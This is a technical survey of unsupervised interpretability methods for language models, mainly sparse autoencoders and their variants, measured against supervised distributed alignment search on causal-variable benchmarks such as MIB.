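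To measure how common this is, they counted words on which all of a letter's own latents are silent and a single other latent carries the letter. The absorption rate is this count divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. It was higher in wider SAEs (those with more latents) and in sparser ones, and absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including TopK SAEs. The measure probably underestimates the problem, since it ignores cases where the main latent is only weakened or several latents share the absorbed direction. Allowing more active latents doesn't fully solve the problem, because the letter latents in less sparse SAEs fired on more of the right words but also on more of the wrong ones.

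### Splitting and composition

A related problem is feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". To detect such cases, they trained a probe on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on, and checked whether an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. A researcher with labels can find both latents and use them together, so this kind of splitting is fairly harmless to them.

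Splitting can also remove a general concept from the dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives the example of punctuation. If a dictionary has an atom for every punctuation mark, a general "punctuation" latent is always active alongside another latent, so dropping it saves one active latent each time. The general direction then survives only as a shared component of the atoms for commas, full stops and so on. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the others". In the earlier example, the "animal" latent became a latent for animals other than dogs.

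With enough atoms, an SAE may also combine concepts that are independent of each other. Suppose a model represents ten colours and ten shapes. A dictionary of 20 atoms describes a red triangle with two active latents, while a dictionary of 100 atoms, one for each combination, needs only one active latent. In the carry example, a dictionary with an atom for each of the 100 pairs of digits would likewise give a sparser code than one with 20 digit atoms, but it would spread the carry over 45 latents, and swapping them would change the digits as well.

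These distortions all require spare atoms, so a larger dictionary can be worse for finding a particular variable even though its training loss is lower.

### Concepts that lie on curves and surfaces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved shapes other than the circle for days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B's activations, including ones for ages, temperatures and colours. They call these shapes manifolds. The model appears to use them, because moving an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed its predictions smoothly.

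A circle lies in a plane, so DAS could swap the day of the week with k = 2. An SAE could do nearly as well with a few atoms that span the plane and together represent every day. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture, and they prove that an idealised encoder achieves it if the dictionary contains k atoms spanning the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, the reconstruction error is small, and no two atoms overlap too much. For a plane, the last condition requires every cosine between atoms to be below 1/3.

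The theorem assumes that the right atoms are already in the dictionary, but the sparsity penalty can favour other ones. Suppose points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and each is reconstructed as a nonnegative combination of the two nearest atoms. The latents add up to 1.27 on average with four evenly spaced atoms, 1.05 with eight, and 1.01 with 24. The reconstruction is perfect each time, so the penalty favours many atoms that each cover a short arc. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports this tendency in SAEs trained on a circle, where the loss kept falling until dozens of latents were used for the circle.

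Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, and none captured the manifolds compactly, since reconstructing a manifold took many more atoms than it had dimensions. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs learned latents for the decade and latents for the final digit, which were active once every ten years. In synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, capture was best with about four active latents and worse with more or fewer, so the choice of sparsity may be part of the problem.

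A researcher who found the whole group of atoms for a circle could still recover its plane, but finding the group without labels is hard. Comparing the directions of the atoms did not work, because atoms for distant parts of a manifold need not be similar. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with a statistical model of which latents tend to be active together and which exclude one another. The model recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one they had not looked for, which tracks uncertainty in scientific measurements. But they consider this grouping an unreliable workaround, because some latents respond to a mixture of things.

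### What a larger dictionary can fix

The case for scale is strongest for rare concepts. Michaud and colleagues analyse a simple model in which each concept is either present or absent and needs one atom. If concept i is present on a fraction pᵢ of inputs, and missing it adds 1 to the loss while representing it adds a sparsity penalty of λ, then including its atom reduces the average loss by pᵢ(1 − λ). The best dictionary of N atoms therefore contains the N most frequent concepts, and enlarging it adds progressively rarer ones. If pᵢ is proportional to i^−(1+α), the reducible part of the loss falls as N^−α, which matches the power laws researchers observe when they train larger SAEs. Michaud and colleagues also cite an Anthropic study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which found that SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of frequency.

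This could explain why a dictionary lacks some target variables. The position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question probably matters in only a tiny fraction of ordinary text, so a small SAE gains little by giving it an atom. A larger dictionary, or one trained on text with more such questions, might include it.

Manifolds complicate this prediction because they can keep using up new atoms. Suppose that every concept is a manifold and that the loss on it falls as n^−β when it has n atoms. If β is less than α, the number of concepts that the dictionary covers grows only as

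N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, ten times as many atoms would cover only about 5.4 times as many concepts. In a simulation where only the most frequent concept was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million concepts. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When their synthetic manifolds also varied in distance from the origin, extra atoms soon stopped being useful, so the problem may be minor in practice.

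Real dictionaries get better in some ways and worse in others as they grow. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of SAE with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, mainly on Gemma-2-2B. The larger SAEs generally reconstructed activations better, as measured by how accurately the model predicted text from the reconstructions. Their latents were also easier to describe, because a language model given a latent's description could better predict when the latent would be active. But the larger SAEs also showed more absorption.

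The larger SAEs also tended to be worse at isolating concepts. Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from biased data, so that it also relied on gender. They then set the latents most related to gender to zero and measured how much the classifier improved at recognising professions. For most types of SAE, the improvement was smaller with a larger dictionary. This decline persisted when they varied the number of latents removed, which suggests that it didn't occur only because 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary.

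All the SAEs were trained on the same amount of data, so the largest may have been undertrained. But more data alone seems unlikely to change the results. SAEs with 16,000 latents reached most of their final performance on many measures within the first tenth of training. Absorption also lowers the loss, so there is no reason to expect longer training to remove it.

Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding by Leask and colleagues that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

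Some reconstruction error may remain however large the dictionary is. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The error varied sharply between layers in a way related to the dimension and curvature of the activations. Six layers had SAEs of enough different sizes to estimate the error an unlimited dictionary would leave, and these estimates followed the same geometric pattern. This is consistent with the idea that flat combinations of a few atoms fit curved shapes poorly, although the estimates extrapolate beyond any dictionary yet trained.

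### Matryoshka SAEs

Absorption lowers the standard loss, so an obvious remedy is to change the loss. Bussmann and colleagues did this with Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. They choose a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m, where m is the size of the full dictionary, and require the first m₁ latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first m₂, and so on:

loss = ‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(m)‖²

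Here x̂(mᵢ) is the reconstruction from only the first mᵢ latents. The full SAE still limits the number of active latents, and a small extra term keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive.

In the example of animals and dogs, with sizes 1 and 2, both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly with two latents. With only the "animal" latent, the faithful dictionary has a squared error of 1 on dogs, which averages 0.05 over all inputs. The absorbing dictionary's "animal" latent doesn't activate on dogs, so its error on them is 2 and its average is 0.10. The new loss is therefore lower for the faithful dictionary, as long as the SAE can activate two latents on a dog. The loss isn't perfect, because tilting the "animal" atom about 9 degrees towards "dog" lowers it a little further, to 0.042.

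Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using five nested sizes. They compared it with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes only the average number of active latents. The results below are for an average of 40 active latents.

| SAE | Absorption rate | Latents per first letter | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.49 | 3 | 72% |
| Matryoshka | 0.05 | 1 | 70% |

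Absorption nearly disappeared, but reconstruction was slightly worse and training took about 50% longer. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption worsened only slightly as Matryoshka SAEs grew, and that their ability to isolate concepts generally improved. However, they did not see the same advantage in isolating concepts in the much smaller Pythia-160M, and the advantage often vanished in SAEs with more than 200 active latents.

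*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested several SAE designs on synthetic activations, where the true concepts are known. Matryoshka SAEs matched those concepts best despite poor reconstruction. Researchers who choose between SAEs by reconstruction error, as many have done, could therefore reject the better dictionary.

Bussmann and colleagues conclude that these failures come from a short-sighted training objective and are not fundamental to SAEs. The evidence supports this for absorption, most of which their method removes without labels. This is some evidence that supervised methods lead because of current technique.

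But the new loss assumes that the general concepts worth preserving are those that explain the most variation in the activations. A general concept with a weak effect on activations may end up in a late group. Latents in the same group are also used in the same reconstructions, so the loss still encourages them to absorb one another, and more than half of the Gemma SAE's latents are in the last group. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that every training run produces the same latents.

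Nesting also doesn't help find variables outside a hierarchy. In the carry example, all digits are equally common and strong, so the loss doesn't favor the direction that adds them up. Matryoshka SAEs were among the five types that failed to capture manifolds in Llama.

### Building the hierarchy into the SAE

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, change the structure of the SAE as well as its loss. Their hierarchical SAE has a top level that works like a TopK SAE, and each top-level atom has its own small SAE attached. The reconstruction is

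x̂ = Σⱼ (zⱼdⱼ + sⱼ)

where the sum runs over the active top-level latents, dⱼ is an atom, zⱼ is its latent, and sⱼ is the contribution of its small SAE. If dⱼ represents "dog", sⱼ might represent whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. The small SAE has 16 or 64 atoms in a subspace of four or eight dimensions, and activates only one at a time. It runs only when its top-level latent is active, so its "corgi" latent cannot be active while "dog" is silent. The loss also includes a tenth of the error that the top level leaves by itself, which encourages the general atoms to be useful on their own.

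On Gemma-2-2B, this design reconstructed activations better than TopK SAEs with the same number of top-level atoms, partly because it has many more atoms overall. A version with 16,384 top-level atoms and 16 under each has about 262,000 lower-level atoms. The design also had less absorption, and its absorption grew more slowly with size.

In another test, Muchane and colleagues translated English passages into other languages and compared the eight most active latents at the end of each version. The English and French sets differed by an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16, a modest improvement on 9.8 for a standard SAE. The researchers also report that some latents remain hard to interpret and that reconstruction is still far from perfect. They are unsure whether this is a basic limit of dictionary learning.

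A hierarchical SAE assumes that each specific concept belongs under one general concept and excludes its siblings. This suits breeds of dog, but the word "short" both starts with S and is an adjective, so it would belong under both concepts. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) proposes learning a more flexible graph of concepts instead. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to a sparsity objective that treats each input separately, and adds a term that rewards consistency across inputs. It reports much less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality.

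## Objectives that use the model's own computation

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but they still learn only from activations. A Matryoshka SAE would therefore learn the same dictionary for networks A and B, which have the same activations but read different directions. A loss that also depends on the model's later layers could distinguish the two networks without any labels for the target variable. This is the most promising way to improve the objective, because the impossibility argument assumes that the loss depends only on activations.

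### Matching the model's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, train SAEs by their effect on the model's predictions. They replace an activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and compare the result with the model's normal output:

loss = KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖z‖₁

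Here y is the model's usual probability distribution over next tokens, and ŷ is the distribution after the replacement. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. This loss does not require the reconstruction to resemble the original activation. The result is called an end-to-end SAE.

Suppose network B's probability of answering "yes" depends only on x₁ + x₂, which is 2.4 for the activation (2, 0.4). An atom along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), can reconstruct the activation as (1.2, 1.2) with a latent of 1.70. The sum is still 2.4, so the output is unchanged, although the standard loss would include a squared error of 1.28. The atom (1, 0) could also preserve the output, by producing (2.4, 0), but it would need a latent of 2.4. An atom at an angle θ to the diagonal needs a latent 1/cos θ times as large as the diagonal atom's. The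 sparsity penalty therefore favours the diagonal, which is the direction DAS would find. For network A, the same output-based objective favours the first axis.

The size of the penalty matters. A TopK SAE limits only the number of active latents, so its objective would not favor the diagonal over (1, 0).

Braun and colleagues tested the idea on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. They compared three SAEs that each started with 46,080 atoms and damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts. One was also trained to reproduce the activations of all the later layers.

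| What the SAE has to match | Average active latents | Atoms in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAEs needed at most about half as many active latents as the standard SAE, and their latents were at least as easy to interpret. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the standard SAE more atoms or twice as much data did not noticeably close the gap. Some advantage is expected, because the end-to-end SAEs were trained on nearly the same quantity that the comparison measures. Still, the result shows that a standard SAE uses many of its latents to represent variation that has little effect on GPT-2's output.

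### The right output by the wrong route

A reconstruction can preserve the model's output while changing how the model computes it. In the earlier carry example, a layer uses twenty atoms to store the ones digits of two numbers, so it represents 17 + 25 as a₇ + b₅. The model's answer depends on these digits only through their sum, 12. An end-to-end SAE could therefore reconstruct the activation as a₆ + b₆, and the model would still answer 42.

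With 19 atoms, one for each sum from 0 to 18, a TopK SAE could preserve every answer with a single active latent, while the faithful dictionary of digits needs two. But seven pairs of digits add up to 12, and the loss doesn't favor any of them, so different training runs could learn different atoms.

In experiments on GPT-2, end-to-end SAEs reconstructed the activations of later layers much worse than standard SAEs did, and two runs with different random seeds learned quite different atoms. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) cites a suggestion that these SAEs achieve a low loss by using parts of the activation space that natural activations don't reach. DAS can exploit a dormant direction in a similar way.

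Braun and colleagues therefore added a penalty for errors in the later layers' activations. If a later layer still stored the 7 and the 5 separately, replacing them with two sixes would increase this penalty. On GPT-2, the penalty made the errors in later layers almost as small as a standard SAE's and made the atoms similar across seeds, while keeping most of the gain in sparsity. But it also encourages the SAE to preserve anything that later layers carry, even information that has little influence on the output.

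Neither the 19 sum atoms nor the twenty digit latents isolate the carry. Swapping the sum latents from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 replaces the ones-digit sum of 12 with 7, so the model answers 37. Removing only the carry would give 32. Swapping all twenty digit latents also gives 37.

### Two readouts leave the basis open

The carry example has a simpler counterpart in two dimensions. Suppose network C computes two yes-or-no answers, one from x₁ + x₂ and the other from x₁ − x₂. These readouts are perpendicular, and together they determine the whole activation. An SAE that matches both answers exactly must therefore preserve the entire plane, but it can represent it with any pair of axes.

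If the activations form a round Gaussian cloud, the sparsity penalty doesn't determine which pair of perpendicular axes to use. One pair may give a smaller sum of latents than another for an individual activation, but the average sum is 1.60 for every pair. (An SAE with spare atoms can reduce the average further by spreading them around the plane.) A network whose two answers depended on x₁ and x₂ separately would need the same plane, and the penalty wouldn't determine its axes either.

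If x₁ and x₂ are sparse concepts, the penalty favours the original axes, which are the wrong pair for network C. When only x₁ is active, with strength 1, a dictionary of the original axes needs one latent of 1, while a dictionary of the diagonals needs two latents of 0.71. The SAE therefore learns x₁ and x₂, and swapping either atom affects both answers.

An output-matching loss removes directions that the model doesn't use, but it may not separate the variables that remain. DAS learns to separate them by using the causal model's outputs after swaps. An end-to-end SAE is trained only to reproduce the model's outputs on unmodified inputs, so even a perfect match would not guarantee that its latents can be swapped separately.

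### Gradients, layers and weights

Olmo and colleagues use the model's computation to choose latents and leave the reconstruction loss alone. They observed that two changes to an activation can be equally large but differ in their effect on the model's prediction loss by a factor of up to 1,000. The gradient g, which gives the slope of the prediction loss in each direction, estimates these effects for small changes. Their gradient SAE modifies TopK by keeping the k latents with the largest values of

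zᵢ(1 + β|Dᵢ·g|)

where Dᵢ is an atom and β sets the weight of the gradient. Latents whose atoms strongly affect the prediction are more likely to stay active, and only active latents get trained. In network B, an atom perpendicular to the diagonal would get no bonus. But the loss still counts reconstruction errors in that direction, so training has an incentive to preserve a variable that the network ignores.

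On GPT-2 Small, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and did slightly less damage to predictions. With 32 active latents, 34% of the gradient SAEs' latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK. Olmo and colleagues also added atoms to the model's activations and measured the change in probability of the tokens each atom points towards. The average increase was over five times as large as for TopK, which suggests that more of the gradient SAEs' atoms directly affect the next token. The test is less informative about variables such as a carry, which affects the answer through further computation.

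A *transcoder* uses the computation of a single layer. It resembles an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and tries to reproduce the layer's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − (Dz + c)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The disconnected dimensions inside an MLP layer can't influence this loss because they don't affect the output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda showed in 2024 that transcoders can help researchers find interpretable circuits in language models.

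Suppose an MLP layer reads the sum of the two digits along w and, if the sum is at least 10, writes the carry along another direction, o. A transcoder could reproduce this with two latents, ReLU(w·x − 9) and ReLU(w·x − 10), whose atoms are o and −o. Both encoder rows would point along w, the direction DAS would find at the layer's input. But nine latents, one for each nonzero first digit, could do the same with at most one active at a time. The latent for 7 would be active when the first digit is 7 and the second is at least 3. Sparsity favours the nine latents, so the transcoder would find o but might not find w.

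In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) also point out that circuits built from sparse latents apply to one input at a time, because different inputs activate different latents. Tracing these circuits usually means replacing parts of the model with approximations.

*Parameter decomposition*, which Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and others introduced in 2025, splits the model's weights, rather than its activations, into components. The components are trained to be simple, to add up to the original weights, and to reproduce the model's usual output on each input using only a few of them. The first demonstrations used toy networks whose mechanisms were already known.

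The method has an obvious appeal here, since networks A and B have different weights. But it does not automatically resolve the ambiguity in network C, whose two readouts form a matrix that we can split in two ways:

[1 1; 1 −1] = [1 1; 0 0] + [0 0; 1 −1]

[1 1; 1 −1] = [1 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 −1]

(A semicolon separates the rows.) The first split has one component for each answer, and the second has one for each input variable. All four components have rank one, so they are equally simple by that measure. The first split needs fewer components per input if most prompts contain only one of the two questions, but the second may need fewer if x₁ and x₂ are rarely active together. The decomposition therefore depends on the data as well as the weights.

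### Concepts inferred from differences in behaviour

In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues add an assumption that can settle the choice of axes. They sort inputs into classes by the model's behaviour and assume that, for every concept, some pair of classes differs in that concept alone. This means that swapping the concept between inputs from the two classes sometimes changes the behaviour from one class to the other, while swapping any other single concept never does.

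Network C has four classes, one for each combination of answers. Both answers are "yes" for the activation (1, −0.5), while for (0.2, −2) the first is "no" and the second is "yes". Copying x₁ + x₂ from (0.2, −2) to (1, −0.5) changes the first answer to "no", and copying x₁ − x₂ changes neither answer. On the original axes, copying x₁ gives (0.2, −0.5) and copying x₂ gives (1, −2). Either copy alone changes the first answer to "no", so the original axes violate the assumption and the diagonals satisfy it.

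The method trains an encoder τ that turns the model's final-layer activation into a few numbers, one for each concept. One part of the loss requires these numbers to predict the class. The other requires that for any two classes, some pair of inputs x and x′ makes

‖τ(x′) − τ(x) − δ‖²

small, where δ is a learned vector with a single nonzero entry. Goyal and colleagues prove that the prediction part fixes the concepts up to an affine transformation, which can still rotate them. Adding the one-concept constraint fixes everything but their order and scale. The proof assumes that the class probabilities depend on the concepts in a log-linear way.

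They tested this on short biographies, with a simulated answer to whether each person earns a six-figure salary. The answer depended on gender only for people in medium-income occupations, so there were four classes. For Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 0.86 on disentanglement, a measure that is 1 when each learned number tracks at most one true concept. Without the one-concept constraint, the score fell to 0.05. The two SAE latents that best predicted the class scored 0.49 in the best layer. Even when they used gender labels to choose one latent and occupation labels to choose the other, the best score was 0.76.

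This is good evidence that the constraint helps when the assumption holds, since Goyal and colleagues designed the simulated answers to satisfy that assumption. They also studied real refusals by Llama, sorting prompts into three groups by how likely the model was to refuse. The two learned axes seemed to represent harmfulness and topic, but there were no known true concepts to compare them with.

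The assumption requires every concept to be the only difference between some pair of behaviours. This excludes some variables that a researcher might want, such as one that always changes the output together with another variable.

### Searching for subspaces without labels

Huang and Hahn look for whole subspaces, as DAS does, but without a causal model. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), rotates the activation space and divides it into several perpendicular subspaces. It then adjusts the rotation so that each activation is close to its nearest neighbour within each subspace:

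loss = (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖hₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − hₙ\*⁽ˢ⁾‖

Here hₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of activation n that lies in subspace s, n\* is the activation nearest to it in that subspace, and N is the number of activations.

The loss suits variables that take one value at a time. Suppose three directions in a horizontal plane represent the possible values of one variable, and two vertical directions represent the values of another. When projected onto the horizontal plane, the activations fall on three lines, so each has close neighbours. A plane that combines one horizontal axis with the vertical axis mixes the two variables, so the activations spread out. Nearest-neighbour distance is also related to entropy, so minimising it tends to make the subspaces statistically independent. NDM starts with small subspaces and merges those that still share a lot of information.

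NDM finds subspaces, but it uses only activations, so the impossibility argument still applies in full. How well NDM works on real models therefore tests the reply to that argument, which is that trained networks tend to arrange their activations in the way they use them.

Huang and Hahn ran five tests on GPT-2 Small, using circuits that earlier research had identified. In each test, they swapped one subspace at a time and measured how unevenly the effect was spread across subspaces. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace accounts for all of it. NDM averaged 0.71. Subspaces made from clusters of SAE atoms averaged 0.56, and random subspaces averaged 0.21.

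One test used sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. Swapping one 64-dimensional subspace reduced the total probability of valid completions by 29.7 percentage points, while no other swap reduced it by more than 5.4. This is quite strong evidence that activations alone can reveal some of the model's variables.

The results varied between tests, and the raw effect of the subject's name was less concentrated with NDM than with the SAE clusters (0.50 against 0.74). Each subspace had at least 32 dimensions, so it may hold several variables. Independence is also the wrong criterion for variables that are correlated in the world. For example, a city's country determines its continent. Huang and Hahn did not try to separate such attributes because they thought NDM might merge them, but the benchmark of Mueller and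 colleagues requires this separation.

### What unlabelled pairs add

Pairs of inputs can reveal concepts that individual inputs don't. Joshi and colleagues use texts such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Three of the five concepts change, but no label says which ones. Their *sparse shift autoencoder* takes the difference δ between the two activations and reconstructs it from as few changes as possible. It minimises

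‖δ − q(r(δ))‖²

on average, where r encodes the difference and q decodes it, and it limits the average number of nonzero entries in r(δ).

Suppose x₁ and x₂ form a round cloud, so we can't identify the axes from its shape. If each pair of inputs differs in only one of the two variables, the differences form a cross along the two axes, and we can read the axes off the plot. If every pair differs in both variables, the differences may form another round cloud, in which case we still can't identify the axes.

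Joshi and colleagues prove that the best sparse shift autoencoder recovers the changing concepts up to order and scale if four conditions hold:

- The model represents concepts linearly.
- The directions of the concepts that change in at least one pair are linearly independent.
- The changes are varied enough to span all of those concepts.
- For each concept k, the pairs in which k stays the same include, between them, a change in every other concept. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously.

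The limit on nonzero entries must equal the true average number of changes. The fourth condition fails if two concepts always change together, but it can hold even if all the concepts except one change in every pair. Concepts that never change within any pair cancel out in the subtraction, so the model can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, but only as many concepts as it has dimensions can change anywhere in the dataset. Random pairs of web texts would probably break this limit, so the guarantee applies to a more restricted collection of pairs.

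Unlabelled pairs don't tell networks A and B apart either, because the same pairs give the same differences in both.

### When a training signal becomes a label

The choice of pairs can carry information about the target variable. If a researcher looking for tense collects pairs that differ only in tense, every difference points along the tense direction, so the dataset contains the same information as labels would. Pairs drawn from a general collection of texts, which differ in an unknown mixture of ways, contain much less.

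A method can reasonably be called unsupervised if a researcher could have fixed its training data and settings before anyone named the target variable. End-to-end SAEs, gradient SAEs and transcoders meet this condition if they are trained on ordinary text, because the model's outputs and weights don't identify the variable under study. Training them only on addition problems would use the knowledge that arithmetic matters, but not that the researcher is looking for a carry. Training standard SAEs on text from the task raises the same issue.

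Goyal and colleagues' method is closer to the boundary between unsupervised and supervised methods. To cluster a model's outputs, someone must choose the task and which outputs to compare, but doesn't need a list of concepts. An expert can also define the classes. If the expert groups answers by whether the addition involved a carry, the classes are labels for the carry.

NDM's training uses no labels, but the choice of its settings relied on known circuits. Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of three settings on GPT-2 and reported the one that scored best on those circuits. The average scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, so the choice mattered. They also picked the best settings for the SAE clusters, which makes that comparison fairer, but a researcher studying an unknown variable could not choose settings this way.

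Weak signals can still be useful, because a method that needs only a broad task or a rough collection of pairs could save the work of specifying the causal model that DAS requires. But the more closely the data follow the target variable, the less a good result shows about what unsupervised learning can do.

The main experiments on end-to-end SAEs, gradient SAEs, NDM and causal differentiating concepts compare them with other dictionaries or unsupervised baselines, not with DAS. Joshi and colleagues report that their method outperformed SAEs and some supervised steering methods in many settings. Steering shifts an activation to change the model's behaviour, so good steering results do not show how well the learned directions would perform in interchange interventions.

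## What the comparisons measured

When an SAE scores below DAS on a real language model, the dictionary may lack the target variable, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong latents. Let A(DAS) be the IIA of DAS on a target variable, A(chosen) the IIA of the latents that the researcher swapped, and A(best) the IIA of the best set of latents in the same dictionary. Then

A(DAS) − A(chosen) = [A(DAS) − A(best)] + [A(best) − A(chosen)]

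The dictionary gap is A(DAS) − A(best), and the selection gap is A(best) − A(chosen). A better way of choosing latents can close the selection gap but not the dictionary gap, which is the only one the impossibility argument concerns.

Nobody can try every set of latents, but the score of any set tried is a lower bound on A(best). Experiments that use labels to choose the latents give the best estimates of the dictionary gap because they leave the least room for a selection gap.

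### Choosing latents with labels

Mueller and colleagues used labels in this way in MIB. Their SAE results cover Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). They focused on tasks that a model gets right at least 75% of the time, so a low IIA is unlikely to mean the model can't do the task.

Their selection step learns a number mᵢ between 0 and 1 for each latent, and replaces the latent's value on the base input with

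(1 − mᵢ) zᵢ(b) + mᵢ zᵢ(s)

Training uses the same objective as DAS and gradually pushes every mᵢ to 0 or 1. Mueller and colleagues also trained a mask like this over the neurons, which are a useful control because they don't require training a dictionary. A dictionary that isolated the model's variables should easily beat them.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists the benchmark's scores alongside newer entries. A few of its figures differ from the original paper's by several points. The table shows IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

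| Target variable | Model | DAS | Masked neurons | Masked SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position | Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer position | Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Answer letter | Gemma-2 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Answer letter | Llama-3.1 | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
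| City's continent | Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| City's continent | Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City's country | Gemma-2 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| City's country | Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| City's language | Gemma-2 | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| City's language | Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
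| Carry | Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carry | Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

When scores were averaged over layers, DAS beat the SAE latents in eleven of the twelve rows, by 8 to 26 points, and the masked neurons beat the SAE latents in all twelve, by 1 to 12 points. In the best layer, the SAE latents beat the neurons three times, by one point each time. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than neurons for this purpose. This is a worse result for SAEs than losing to DAS, because DAS optimises the score directly and neurons have no such advantage.

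The layer average includes layers where the model may not have computed the variable yet, so the best layer is a fairer test of whether a dictionary contains the variable. For the answer letter, the SAE latents nearly matched DAS in Llama's best layer. But swapping the whole activation scored 100% there, so any dictionary with good reconstructions could have done well.

The answer's position is a harder test. In the best layer of Gemma-2, DAS scored 93%, swapping the whole activation scored 77%, and the SAE latents scored 65%. The mask could have selected every latent, which would have replaced everything except the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Either that part matters a lot, or the training selected a clearly worse set of latents than another one available. In the second case, some of the 28-point difference between DAS and the SAE latents is a selection gap,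 even though the selection used labels.

A shortage of training data may explain a little of the gap between SAE latents and DAS, but not most of it. The multiple-choice task has only 110 training examples, while a mask over SAE latents has thousands of entries to set. ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions in the same format, has 2,251 examples, about twenty times as many. On the answer's position in Gemma-2, averaged over layers, DAS scored 76% on ARC-Easy, masked neurons 63% and SAE latents 54%. SAE latents therefore trailed DAS by 22 points, compared with 26 on the smaller task.

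### The exception on addition

The SAE latents beat DAS in only one row, the carry in Gemma-2. Mueller and colleagues reported best-layer scores of 46% for the SAE latents and 37% for DAS. The later table gives 44% and 35%, which is also a nine-point difference.

The SAE latents' lead over DAS is weak evidence that the SAE found a carry. Masks over neurons and principal components also beat DAS, scoring 43% and 44%, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from anything the SAE learned. A mask over neurons swaps a linear subspace that DAS could have found with the right number of dimensions. The DAS run must therefore have missed the best subspace, which is possible because the argument that DAS never loses assumes an ideal search. In Llama-3.1, where scores were higher, DAS beat the SAE latents 65% to 55%.

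### Newer entries have widened the lead

The 2025 shared task invited other researchers to submit methods to the benchmark. One team entered the competition for locating variables. It submitted two methods that extend DAS, and nobody submitted an unsupervised method.

The simpler entry passes the rotated activation through tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. The other also adds a small neural network during training. On Llama-3.1, the simpler entry raised the layer average from 75% to 84% for a city's continent, from 58% to 70% for its country and from 63% to 72% for its language, which left the SAE latents 17 to 20 points behind. On the carry, the simpler entry scored 53% and DAS scored 54%.

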